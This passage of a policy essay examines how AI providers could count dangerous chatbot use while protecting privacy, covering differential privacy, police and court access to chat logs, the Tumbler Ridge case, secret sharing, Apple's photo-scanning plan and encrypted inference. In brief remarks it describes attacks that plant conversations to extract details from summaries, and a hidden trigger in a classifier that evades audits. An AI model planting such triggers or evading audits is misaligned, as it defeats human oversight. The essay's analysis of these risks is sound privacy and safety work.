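Building the keyword list from private conversations weakens the privacy guarantee a little more. In the main tests, $\varepsilon$ was about 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the strictest. At 5, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 150, so even the strictest setting tested gave only a weak guarantee.

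Urania's summaries lost a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics from a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in them. It was 91% without noise, 72% at the loosest noise setting and 8% at the strictest. From the loosest setting to the strictest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-style summary was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappeared first. If the rare ones did, dangerous uses would probably be among them.

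Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, emphasise that language models comparing the two kinds of summary chose Urania's up to 70% of the time. But both kinds were poor, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

The privacy test comparing Urania with a copy of Clio is also weak. An attacker tried to tell whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. With only 200 runs, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

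*CLIOPATRA* provides better evidence. The attacker's confident guesses were right 100% of the time against Clio, compared with 15% to 51% against Urania at $\varepsilon = 25$ and 58% to 100% at $\varepsilon = 50$. The noise therefore helped even at settings where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. Peter Kairouz worked on both papers, so independent replication would be useful.

Google has since used Urania with a far stricter limit. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04. One conversation could therefore change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. The limit again applies to each conversation, so 30 from one person could change that probability by a factor of up to about 3.3.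 With so many conversations, the noise distorts large clusters less, and the study still described about 800 clusters. But requests for cartoon portraits are common, so the study doesn't show that Urania could find three people asking about a pathogen.

If officials already know which dangers they want to count, they may not need written summaries. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that sorts conversations into categories and publishes an artificial table with nearly the same statistics, again under differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a model using that table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 6% using Urania's summaries. Chen and colleagues designed their system for such questions and acknowledge that their reference answers may favour it, but the gap is large. A table of counts also has no sentences that could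 leak someone's medical history. Written summaries are more useful for discovering dangers that nobody thought to list.

### What each observer can still see

All these protections apply to what leaves the system. Liu and colleagues say Urania doesn't address the risks of collecting conversations in one place. Anthropic's threat model excludes the company's own handling of user data, its internal use of the tool and the security of its computers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company also passes aggregated findings about misuse to its Safeguards team and still holds the conversations behind them.

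The table assumes an ordinary server that stores readable conversations.

| Observer | What written summaries hide | What exact counts hide | What differentially private output hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Usually names, but planted conversations may expose details | Everyone's words, but small or overlapping counts may expose a person | Most of any one conversation's effect, if $\varepsilon$ is small |
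| Regulator receiving only the output | The same, though other records may help it recognise someone | The same, though more detailed tables make subtraction easier | The same, whatever other records it holds |
| Provider staff with access to the conversations | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Intruder who reaches the stored conversations | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Tests for leaking counts

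Nobody seems to have published an attack on plain counts of dangerous AI use. An auditor could run one by creating an invented user and tossing a coin to decide whether that user sends a dangerous request in a given month. The attacker would receive every published figure, along with the true number of flags from everyone else, and guess how the coin fell. If the figures leaked nothing, the attacker would be right half the time. Differential privacy limits the success rate to

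$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 52.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It would take about 1,600 guesses to distinguish 52.5% from 50% with reasonable confidence, so the auditor would have to rerun the reporting software on artificial data instead of waiting 133 years for real monthly reports.

The auditor should repeat the test with users who send 30 requests, with tables broken down by region and product, and with an attacker who can plant accounts. For written summaries, a provider could let outsiders plant conversations about invented patients in its live service before a real study, while keeping its sampling and human review. That would show whether the attack in *CLIOPATRA* is practical against a working system. Neither the laboratory copy nor the Imperial audit could establish this.

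## Whether governments can obtain what the provider has read

A detective who reads that 95 people asked for help with malware in March can demand the conversations from the provider. A law under which providers report only totals to the state therefore limits one way the state can get information from them, but leaves at least five others open.

### Subpoenas, warrants and referrals

OpenAI (2026) describes four of these channels in a policy on government requests that took effect in January. American investigators can often issue a subpoena, which is a written demand for evidence, without a judge's approval. They can use it to obtain account details such as a name and e-mail address, but they need a search warrant or its equivalent to obtain prompts and responses. A judge should issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a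 crime.

Officials who don't have a warrant yet can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. OpenAI discloses nothing at that stage, but the data will still exist when the warrant arrives. In an emergency, officials can request data without going to a judge. They have to describe the danger and explain why there is no time for legal process, and OpenAI then decides whether disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

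The fifth channel is voluntary referral, in which the company contacts the police on its own initiative. No official has to suspect anyone, and no judge sees the evidence beforehand.

Official requests are still rare but increasing quickly. OpenAI received 13 requests for conversation content in the second half of 2024. Its *Trust & transparency* reports 146 for the first half of 2026.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
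|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two content requests in that period, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It reports national-security demands separately and only in broad bands; for 2024, the band was 0 to 99.

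These numbers are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI's content requests have increased elevenfold in 18 months. Demand for a new kind of evidence can grow much faster. Google received its first warrant to identify phones near a crime scene in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

OpenAI discloses far more information through reports it makes itself than in response to government requests. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 child-safety reports, more than 860 for every content request it received. Outsiders know least about referrals for threats of violence, where OpenAI has the most discretion, because the same page gives no figure for them.

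### Whether users give up their privacy by typing

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a search usually requires a warrant. But courts have often held that demanding records from a company is not a search. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that a bank customer couldn't reasonably expect cheques and deposit slips to stay private, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank and its employees saw them. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. Applied without exceptions, it would remove Fourth Amendment protection from everything an American types into a chatbot.

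Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in e-mails stored by a provider (Suarez and Mieczkowski, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used.

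The latest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had made Google search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the scene. The government argued that the defendant had shared his movements with Google by switching on its Location History feature. On June 29 the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search, even though it covered only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion compared the location record to e-mails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

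That comparison should help chatbot users. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) identifies two questions in the opinion: how sensitive the data are, and whether people shared them because they wanted the company itself to control and use them. Chat logs are easily sensitive enough. Prosecutors have a better argument on the second question, since users write prompts and send them to the company for its model to use. But users generally want an answer from the model and don't want the company to study their words. Kagan also wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

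No Supreme Court decision settles whether prompts are protected, and some judges have rejected similar privacy claims. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff found that a defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality in conversations with Claude. According to the law firm O'Melveny, one reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy reserved the right to give data to third parties, including government regulators. The ruling predated *Chatrie* and concerned lawyer-client privilege, which has stricter requirements than the Fourth Amendment. Fallon reports that Pennsylvania's highest court, also before *Chatrie*, held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches.

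Prosecutors could also argue that a telemetry law weakens the protection of users' content. The court in *Warshak* said that a provider's mere ability to open e-mails did not end their protection, but that a stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" them might. A telemetry law would have every provider announce a similar intention. Users could answer with *Smith* itself, in which the Court warned that the government couldn't abolish the right to privacy at home by announcing that it would enter every house without a warrant. That answer seems right, but a legislature could remove the doubt by stating that compulsory inspection doesn't reduce anyone's protection.

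The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also protects users by limiting what providers may disclose to the government. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and responses are both "contents" of communications under the act, and that officials therefore need a warrant to get them. Courts have treated words typed into search engines as contents, which supports her reading. Investigators who sought ChatGPT records in 2025 also cited the act, though she concedes that they may simply have copied a standard form.

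For now, the police usually need a warrant to make a provider hand over conversations. The act restricts voluntary referral much less, because it allows emergency disclosures and some reports that a company chooses to make.

### From a total to a list

A warrant does not have to name a suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes one that federal investigators obtained in September 2025 in a child-exploitation case. They knew their suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the person who had entered that prompt.

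Lawyers call a warrant to identify a user from a known prompt a reverse warrant, because investigators start with what someone did and try to find out who did it. Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI could find one account by its prompt, it could probably list every account that had entered a particular prompt. OpenAI's policy requires officials to unambiguously identify the accounts they want, so the company has grounds to refuse such a request.

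Telemetry makes reverse warrants more tempting to police if the provider keeps its labels. Once a company publishes a count of 95, the police know that it may have a list of 95 accounts, which they can describe in one sentence in a warrant application.

Accuracy also works against users here. In the earlier example, only about one flag in a thousand was right, which is hopeless as probable cause. Suppose a closer second look keeps the 95 dangerous interactions and wrongly confirms 100 others. A listed interaction is now dangerous with probability

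$$\frac{95}{95+100}\approx 0.49.$$

A judge might well call that a fair probability, although asking for malware isn't always a crime. Besides making the count useful to officials, the second look therefore makes the list behind it useful to the police.

American courts haven't settled whether the government can lawfully demand such lists. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that warrants for every phone in an area were general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Chatrie* whether they are. Laperruque and Ringrose include searches by AI prompt among those whose limits lower courts must now work out.

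### Conversations for a copyright case

Private parties can also use lawsuits to force a provider to produce what it has stored, for reasons unrelated to danger. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on June 26, according to *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025). Suarez and Mieczkowski say the order covered temporary sessions and chats that users had deleted. The court later scaled it back, but lawyers could still demand the data OpenAI had already preserved.

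One ChatGPT user complained that this was mass surveillance. Wang rejected the comparison, writing that "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency", according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of EFF said it was "only a matter of time" before police and private litigants sought chat histories for all sorts of purposes.

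The publishers then sought the conversations themselves. They wanted 120 million, according to The Decoder (2025), and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000 chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. In December OpenAI (2025) objected that these were private conversations, but Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s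 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Wang was right that handing conversations to lawyers under court-imposed restrictions is very different from handing them to the police. Still, almost none of the people who wrote them had anything to do with the lawsuit, and removing names doesn't fully hide a person whose chats describe their life. Litigants would want an archive of flagged conversations at least as much. If malware shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers might want everything the provider's malware classifier had flagged that year.

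### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so private companies can search their own systems without violating it. If a company's employee opens a customer's file and gives it to the police, the police generally don't need a warrant to look at what the employee saw, but they need one to look further.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of an e-mail's four attached images to a known picture of child abuse. AOL forwarded the e-mail to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. The appeals court held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least acting for it, and that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search.

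Courts disagree about whether the government needs a warrant to open files that only software has examined. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), one appeals court ruled that a detective could open images without one because software had matched them to known files, which left almost no doubt about what they showed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another court ruled against the government because nobody at Google had looked at Wilson's files before an investigator did.

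A language classifier's flag is much less certain than a match to a known image. Police who opened a flagged conversation would learn far more than "possible malware", so they might need a warrant even under the reasoning in *Reddick*. But if the provider's staff had already read the conversation, the police could argue that they were only repeating a private search. Human review, which protects users from the classifier's mistakes, can therefore weaken their protection against warrantless searches.

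All of this assumes that the company searches by choice. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that made private railways test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied because a railway that complied was acting under government compulsion. It held that the Amendment also applied to tests that the rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

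A law that made providers classify every conversation would probably turn them into agents of the state for that purpose. The government could argue that software which only adds to a total doesn't search anyone, and courts haven't yet had to decide whether that is right. Even if it is a search, it could be lawful. The Court allowed the railway tests without warrants because they were meant to prevent accidents. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), however, it rejected a public hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients because the hospital had designed the programme with the police to collect evidence against the patients. Courts would therefore be much more likely to uphold a programme that produced only safety statistics than one that also sent flags to detectives.

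Congress avoided this problem in its law on child-abuse material. Providers must report apparent child-abuse material once they know about it, but the statute says they need not monitor users or search for it. Courts have relied on that distinction to treat companies' scanning as private. OpenAI says the reports may include information about the user and the illegal content, and that NCMEC reviews them and sends them to the police.

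Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Intermediaries may still scan voluntarily, and hosting companies must tell the authorities if they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. How far chatbots count as intermediaries is unsettled. If they do, a national law requiring every provider to classify every conversation would be hard to reconcile with Article 8, though a later EU law could make an exception.

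Neither model suits telemetry well. If a law required providers to report only the dangerous use they happened to find, a company that never looked could truthfully report zero. Requiring providers to look for dangerous use would improve the statistics but make a court challenge more likely.

Governments can also press companies without passing a law. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose them if Anthropic breaks its commitments. If a report from Anthropic led to a user's prosecution, the user's lawyer would have good grounds to argue that the company had searched on the government's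 behalf.

### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest case for letting providers report individuals is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. According to Global News, OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police because it saw no "credible or imminent planning" of violence. Global News also reported that, after the shooting, OpenAI found a second account belonging to the attacker, which its system for catching banned users had missed. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes an allegation from November that the chatbot also gave the attacker advice on assembling and using weapon accessories.

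Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its practices quickly or face legislation, according to The Logic. In a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, OpenAI wrote that it had already lowered its threshold for contacting the police and would refer the banned account to them if it discovered the account today. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. Tumbler Ridge Lines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in March to apply the new standard to cases the company had flagged earlier.

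Legal changes have been slower. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. In September British Columbia announced a lawsuit in California over OpenAI's failure to notify the police. Its attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) says it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law.

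British Columbia's government believes the case shows that a company that reads threats should pass them on. *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (Rossland Telegraph, 2026) quotes the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, as saying that the people of Tumbler Ridge "deserve answers and accountability". It is hard to disagree that the police should have had a chance to look into the account. Telemetry would not have given them that chance, because in June 2025 the attacker would have added one to a monthly total of violent conversations, and nobody in government would have known whose conversation it was.

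Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, which came more than seven months after the ban. OpenAI had already found and examined the account, so the case is good evidence for a lower referral threshold but much weaker evidence that providers need to inspect more conversations.

A civil libertarian can see the same events as a private company becoming a police informant. Ministers threatened OpenAI with legislation, and it promised closer contact with the police. People whose conversations fell short of the old threshold now face a second review under a looser one, months after writing them. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, says that talks between Solomon and Altman reportedly covered letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. Experts would probably make better decisions than a company worried about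 lawsuits, but they would be reading people's conversations without anyone having shown a judge evidence against those people.

Both concerns are justified, which makes it hard to argue that providers should report only totals. After a massacre, few politicians would defend a rule that had stopped a company from warning the police. A more durable law would permit referrals for serious threats to life, but keep the information gathered for counting away from the people who make those referrals.

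### Protecting the copy that stays behind

The American census offers a precedent. The St. Regis Paper Company had sent confidential forms to the Census Bureau and kept copies. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected the forms held by the bureau, but that another federal agency could demand the company's copies. Congress changed the law the following year to make such copies immune from legal process.

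Besides controlling what the government receives, a telemetry law would need to stop police, regulators and private litigants from obtaining or using the labels and review notes that providers create for the count. It should also require providers to delete those records once they have produced the total, and forbid demands covering everyone in a category, such as all the accounts flagged for malware in March. The police could still get a warrant for a named suspect's ordinary chats.

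Referrals need their own rules. A legislature could define what danger justifies a referral, require the provider to report each one to a judge soon afterwards, and make it publish how many referrals it made and how many led to charges. OpenAI already promises to notify users about government demands, after a delay if the law requires one. Extending that promise to referrals would give people who had done nothing wrong a chance to complain.

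Legislatures can also take such protections away. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. Providers can guard against a change in the law by deleting records or processing them in sealed hardware, so that they have no readable records to hand over. Google similarly moved Location History data from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant that led to Chatrie's arrest.

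## Whether classifying on the device or under encryption removes the inspector

Some engineers would inspect conversations on people's phones, much as Google moved its location records there. Software on the phone would label each conversation and send the provider only what is needed to calculate a total. Other engineers would have servers label the text while it stays encrypted. In both designs, nobody at the provider needs readable text to produce the count. But the provider may still have that text for another reason, and somebody still has to decide what the software looks for.

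### Labels that are sometimes wrong on purpose

Suppose Maria's phone labels her 1 for March if she asked a chatbot for help with malware and 0 if she didn't. In a method called randomised response, the phone usually sends the true label, but with a fixed probability $p$ it sends the opposite. Anyone who receives a 1 can't be sure it is true.

Now suppose that 1,000 people take part, that 100 of them have a true label of 1, and that $p$ is 1/4. On average, 75 of those 100 phones send a 1, and so do 225 of the other 900, which makes 300 in all. The analyst knows $p$ and can correct for it. If $n$ is the number of phones and $F$ is the number of 1s received, the estimate is

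$$\hat{C} = \frac{F - pn}{1 - 2p} = \frac{300 - 250}{0.5} = 100.$$

This is the same as the earlier correction for false flags, except that the analyst knows the error rate exactly because the designers chose it. If the true number is 100 out of 1,000, chance would typically put the estimate off by about 27, which is tolerable. The typical error grows to about 8,700 if the true number is 100 out of 100 million, and that is too large to tolerate.

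The designers could reduce the error to about 50 by flipping only one label in 40,000. The provider would then receive about 2,600 reports of malware use, of which 100 were true, and a phone with a true label of 1 would be 40,000 times more likely to report a 1 than any other phone. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes the opposite problem, in which flipping too many labels makes the count unreliable. If 1% of a million phones have a sensitive app and each phone flips its answer 49% of the time, the analyst will wrongly conclude that no phone has it about a third of the time.

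A relay can hide which phone sent a report. In *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme* (Odoh, 2025), the relay receives the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the report, while the server decrypts the report but doesn't receive the address. Odoh tested the software on invented fitness data about walking, running and sleeping. All three are common, so the test is little evidence of how well the software would count rare dangers.

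### Three users and two servers

Secret sharing works much better for rare events because it produces an exact total. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh start with a simple version in which each phone splits its label into random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each server.

Suppose Maria, Tom and Aisha take part and there are two servers. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 11 hours, so 12 becomes 1 and 13 becomes 2.

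| | True label | Share sent to server A | Share sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Tom | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Aisha | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Total on the clock | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Maria's phone picks the 7 at random and then calculates the 4 that brings the total to 11, which is 0 on the clock. Server A would be just as likely to receive a 7 if her label were 1, so the 7 gives no information about her. Each server adds up its own column and publishes the total. The totals are 9 and 4, which make 13, or 2 on the clock, so two people asked for help with malware. A real system would use a clock with more hours than there are users.

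The two servers' operators could recover Maria's label by combining their shares, so the protection depends on at least one of them refusing. A provider that ran both servers could recover the label on its own. It could instead run one and ask a university or a digital-rights group to run the other. The operators could also add noise to the total to provide differential privacy.

In the simple version, one phone could ruin the count by sending shares of 5,000 instead of 0 or 1. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh solved this with a short proof that the servers check together without learning the label. With five servers around the world, their system was 5.7 times slower than one that collected the data openly, while a system using an older kind of proof was 267 times slower. A phone needed 26 milliseconds to prepare answers to 434 yes-or-no questions. A user who controls the device can still make it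 report 0 whatever the conversation says. The proposed fix is to have the device prove that it correctly ran the agreed classifier on the real text.

The classifier's mistakes are harder to correct. In the earlier example, 100,000 ordinary conversations were wrongly flagged, and a second check cleared most of them. Secret sharing prevents the servers from identifying which conversations to recheck. The phone would have to run the second check, probably with a weaker model than a provider could run.

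### The letter still goes to the provider

Classifying a prompt on the user's device hides the label from the provider, but a cloud chatbot still receives the prompt itself. If Maria sends her letter about Mr Hobbs to such a chatbot, the provider can run its own classifier on the letter, just as it could if the count were sealed.

Local classification still has some value in this case. The provider can report a total without creating a list of flagged accounts, so the police can't demand that list. But Maria has to trust the provider not to make one for other reasons.

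The letter would stay private if the chatbot also ran on her own computer. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose this for most everyday use in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*. They calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 38 gigabytes, could produce 10 or 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on a high-end Apple computer. That is fast enough for a conversation, but it is only a calculation, and one of their tables assumes 32 per second for the same chip. Vinjam also has patent applications covering parts of the design. The companies with the strongest models don't let people download them, so users must send their prompts to a remote server to use one.

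### Apple's plan to check photographs

In the best-known attempt at classification on the device, Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known child-abuse images as they uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple (2021) explained the design in a security review.

The phone would compute a short fingerprint of each picture, called a NeuralHash, which was meant to stay the same if the picture was resized or cropped. It would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted database of fingerprints of known abuse images. Because of the encryption, the phone couldn't determine whether the picture matched. It would put the result in an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload it with the picture.

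Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching pictures only after an account passed a threshold number of matches, which Apple expected to set at 30. Each match in effect supplied one piece of a key, and too few pieces revealed nothing. The phone also mixed in dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches of someone below the threshold. Once an account passed it, Apple's staff would look at low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. If they confirmed the abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

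The threshold was there to protect people from false matches. Apple found three in a test on 100 million ordinary photographs, but to be cautious it assumed a rate of one in a million. Someone with five million photographs would then have five false matches on average. If these were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be

$$\sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-5}\,5^k}{k!} \approx 3 \times 10^{-14},$$

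which is well below Apple's promised limit of one in a trillion per account. Independence is a generous assumption, since people often take several nearly identical pictures. It also fails if someone is trying to cause false matches. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, report that within 48 hours of the NeuralHash code becoming public, people had constructed unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple planned to catch these with a second, secret fingerprint and its human reviewers.

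Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In August 2023, the head of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, asked the company to revive it. Apple (2023) replied that scanning was not practically possible without endangering users' security and privacy. It feared that thieves would exploit the system and that governments would want it extended to messages, or to political and religious material. It also said that other companies' systems had caught innocent parents for sharing pictures of their babies.

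Apple kept a feature that warns children about nude images. Its classifier runs on the device and sends Apple nothing, so the company evidently objected less to local classification than to a system that reported its customers.

Telemetry would publish a count without revealing accounts or reporting customers. Apple's plan exposed the accounts with many matches and hid the numbers for everybody else. The danger of a false accusation is therefore much smaller with telemetry, but the danger that someone changes what the software looks for is just as large.

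### Who chooses what to count

Abelson and colleagues are 14 security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern cryptography. They accept that scanning on the device can leave encryption technically intact, but say this is little comfort if software has already searched the message. In their view, only a policy decision keeps such software limited to abuse images, and a software update would be enough to extend it from pictures to text. Their example is Green Dam, which China ordered onto new computers in 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them. It had a flaw that let any website a user visited take over the computer.

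For telemetry, the objection fits in one line. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings that determine what the classifier flags. The total is

$$C_\theta = \sum_{x \in X} f_\theta(x).$$

Secret sharing hides each $f_\theta(x)$ but, like the noise in Google's sealed system, does not restrict $\theta$. If a government had the classifier count people organising strikes instead of people writing malware, regional totals would show where strikes were coming. A classifier could also flag only messages that mention Mr Hobbs, and an exact total of 1 would reveal that somebody had complained about him.

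Apple had tried to prevent this kind of misuse. A fingerprint could enter its database only if child-safety organisations under two different governments had both submitted it. Every user worldwide would receive the same database as part of the operating system. Apple would also publish a code identifying each version of the database, so that users could check that their phones had the same version and auditors could check how Apple had built it. Abelson and colleagues replied that Apple could drop these rules under pressure and that governments can cooperate, as Russia and Belarus might. They pointed out that Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

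Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered the critics in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They proposed that searches fail unless the database matched its published version, and that outside auditors be able to inspect the images behind it. If someone secretly added pictures of cats, the company's moderators would start receiving cat pictures and notice. They also argued that antivirus and anti-fraud software already examines people's devices, sometimes to the user's disadvantage.

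These answers work well for a list of known photographs, because an auditor can look at every picture, but less well for a language classifier, which has no such list. Auditors can use a published code to prove that everyone has the same classifier, but not to prove what it will flag. They could test it on thousands of sample conversations, but Abelson and colleagues warn that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it, and the samples might never set it off.

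A design that reveals only totals also prevents the provider's moderators from reading flagged conversations, so nobody would notice if half of those conversations came to be about strikes. This removes one of the checks on whoever chooses the classifier.

Some protection would have to come from law instead. A legislature could list the permitted categories and require a body independent of both the provider and the government to approve each new version. The protection would still depend on how accurately software could identify each category. Abelson and colleagues mention that Europol, the EU's police agency, searches text with about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. If such a list were used on everyone's phones, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists.

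### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, Maria wants a server to add 3 and 5. She hides them by adding 100 to the first and 200 to the second, and sends 103 and 205. The server returns 308, and she subtracts 300 to get 8. Real schemes use much stronger disguises and also allow multiplication. In general, for a calculation $f$ and private data $x$,

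$$\text{Dec}\big(\text{Eval}(f, \text{Enc}(x))\big) = f(x).$$

Here Enc encrypts the data, Eval is the server's work on the encrypted version, and Dec decrypts the result, which requires a secret key. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and engineers replace the other steps with approximations built from these. Each multiplication brings the encrypted number closer to being unusable, so the server must regularly refresh it with a slow step called bootstrapping.

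Multi-party computation extends the secret sharing described above. Maria's phone would split her whole letter into shares, and the servers would run the classifier on it together. Each server can add shares by itself. But suppose they need to multiply $x$ by $y$, where server A holds $x_1$ and $y_1$, and server B holds $x_2$ and $y_2$. Then

$$xy = (x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2) = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1.$$

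The last two terms combine numbers from different servers, so the servers have to exchange masked messages to compute them. A language model needs billions of multiplications, which create enormous traffic even when processed in large batches.

### What encrypted models cost in 2026

Reading a short text under homomorphic encryption has become much faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports running BERT-Base, a small 2018 model often used for classification, in 24.6 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. The paper also reports running Llama-3-8B, the model in the OpenPcc prototype, on a text with 128 private tokens, or roughly 100 words.

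Writing an answer is much slower, because each new token depends on the previous one. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) kept the whole process on the server so the user could go offline until the answer was ready. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The table gives the homomorphic timings on Nvidia's H100.

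| Encrypted task | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base reads a short text (You and colleagues) | 15.0 seconds | 4.94 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B reads a short text (You and colleagues) | 94.5 seconds | 25.3 seconds |
| GPT-2 small processes a prompt (Kanpak and Unat) | 4,630 seconds | not measured |
| GPT-2 small writes one token (Kanpak and Unat) | 544 seconds | not measured |

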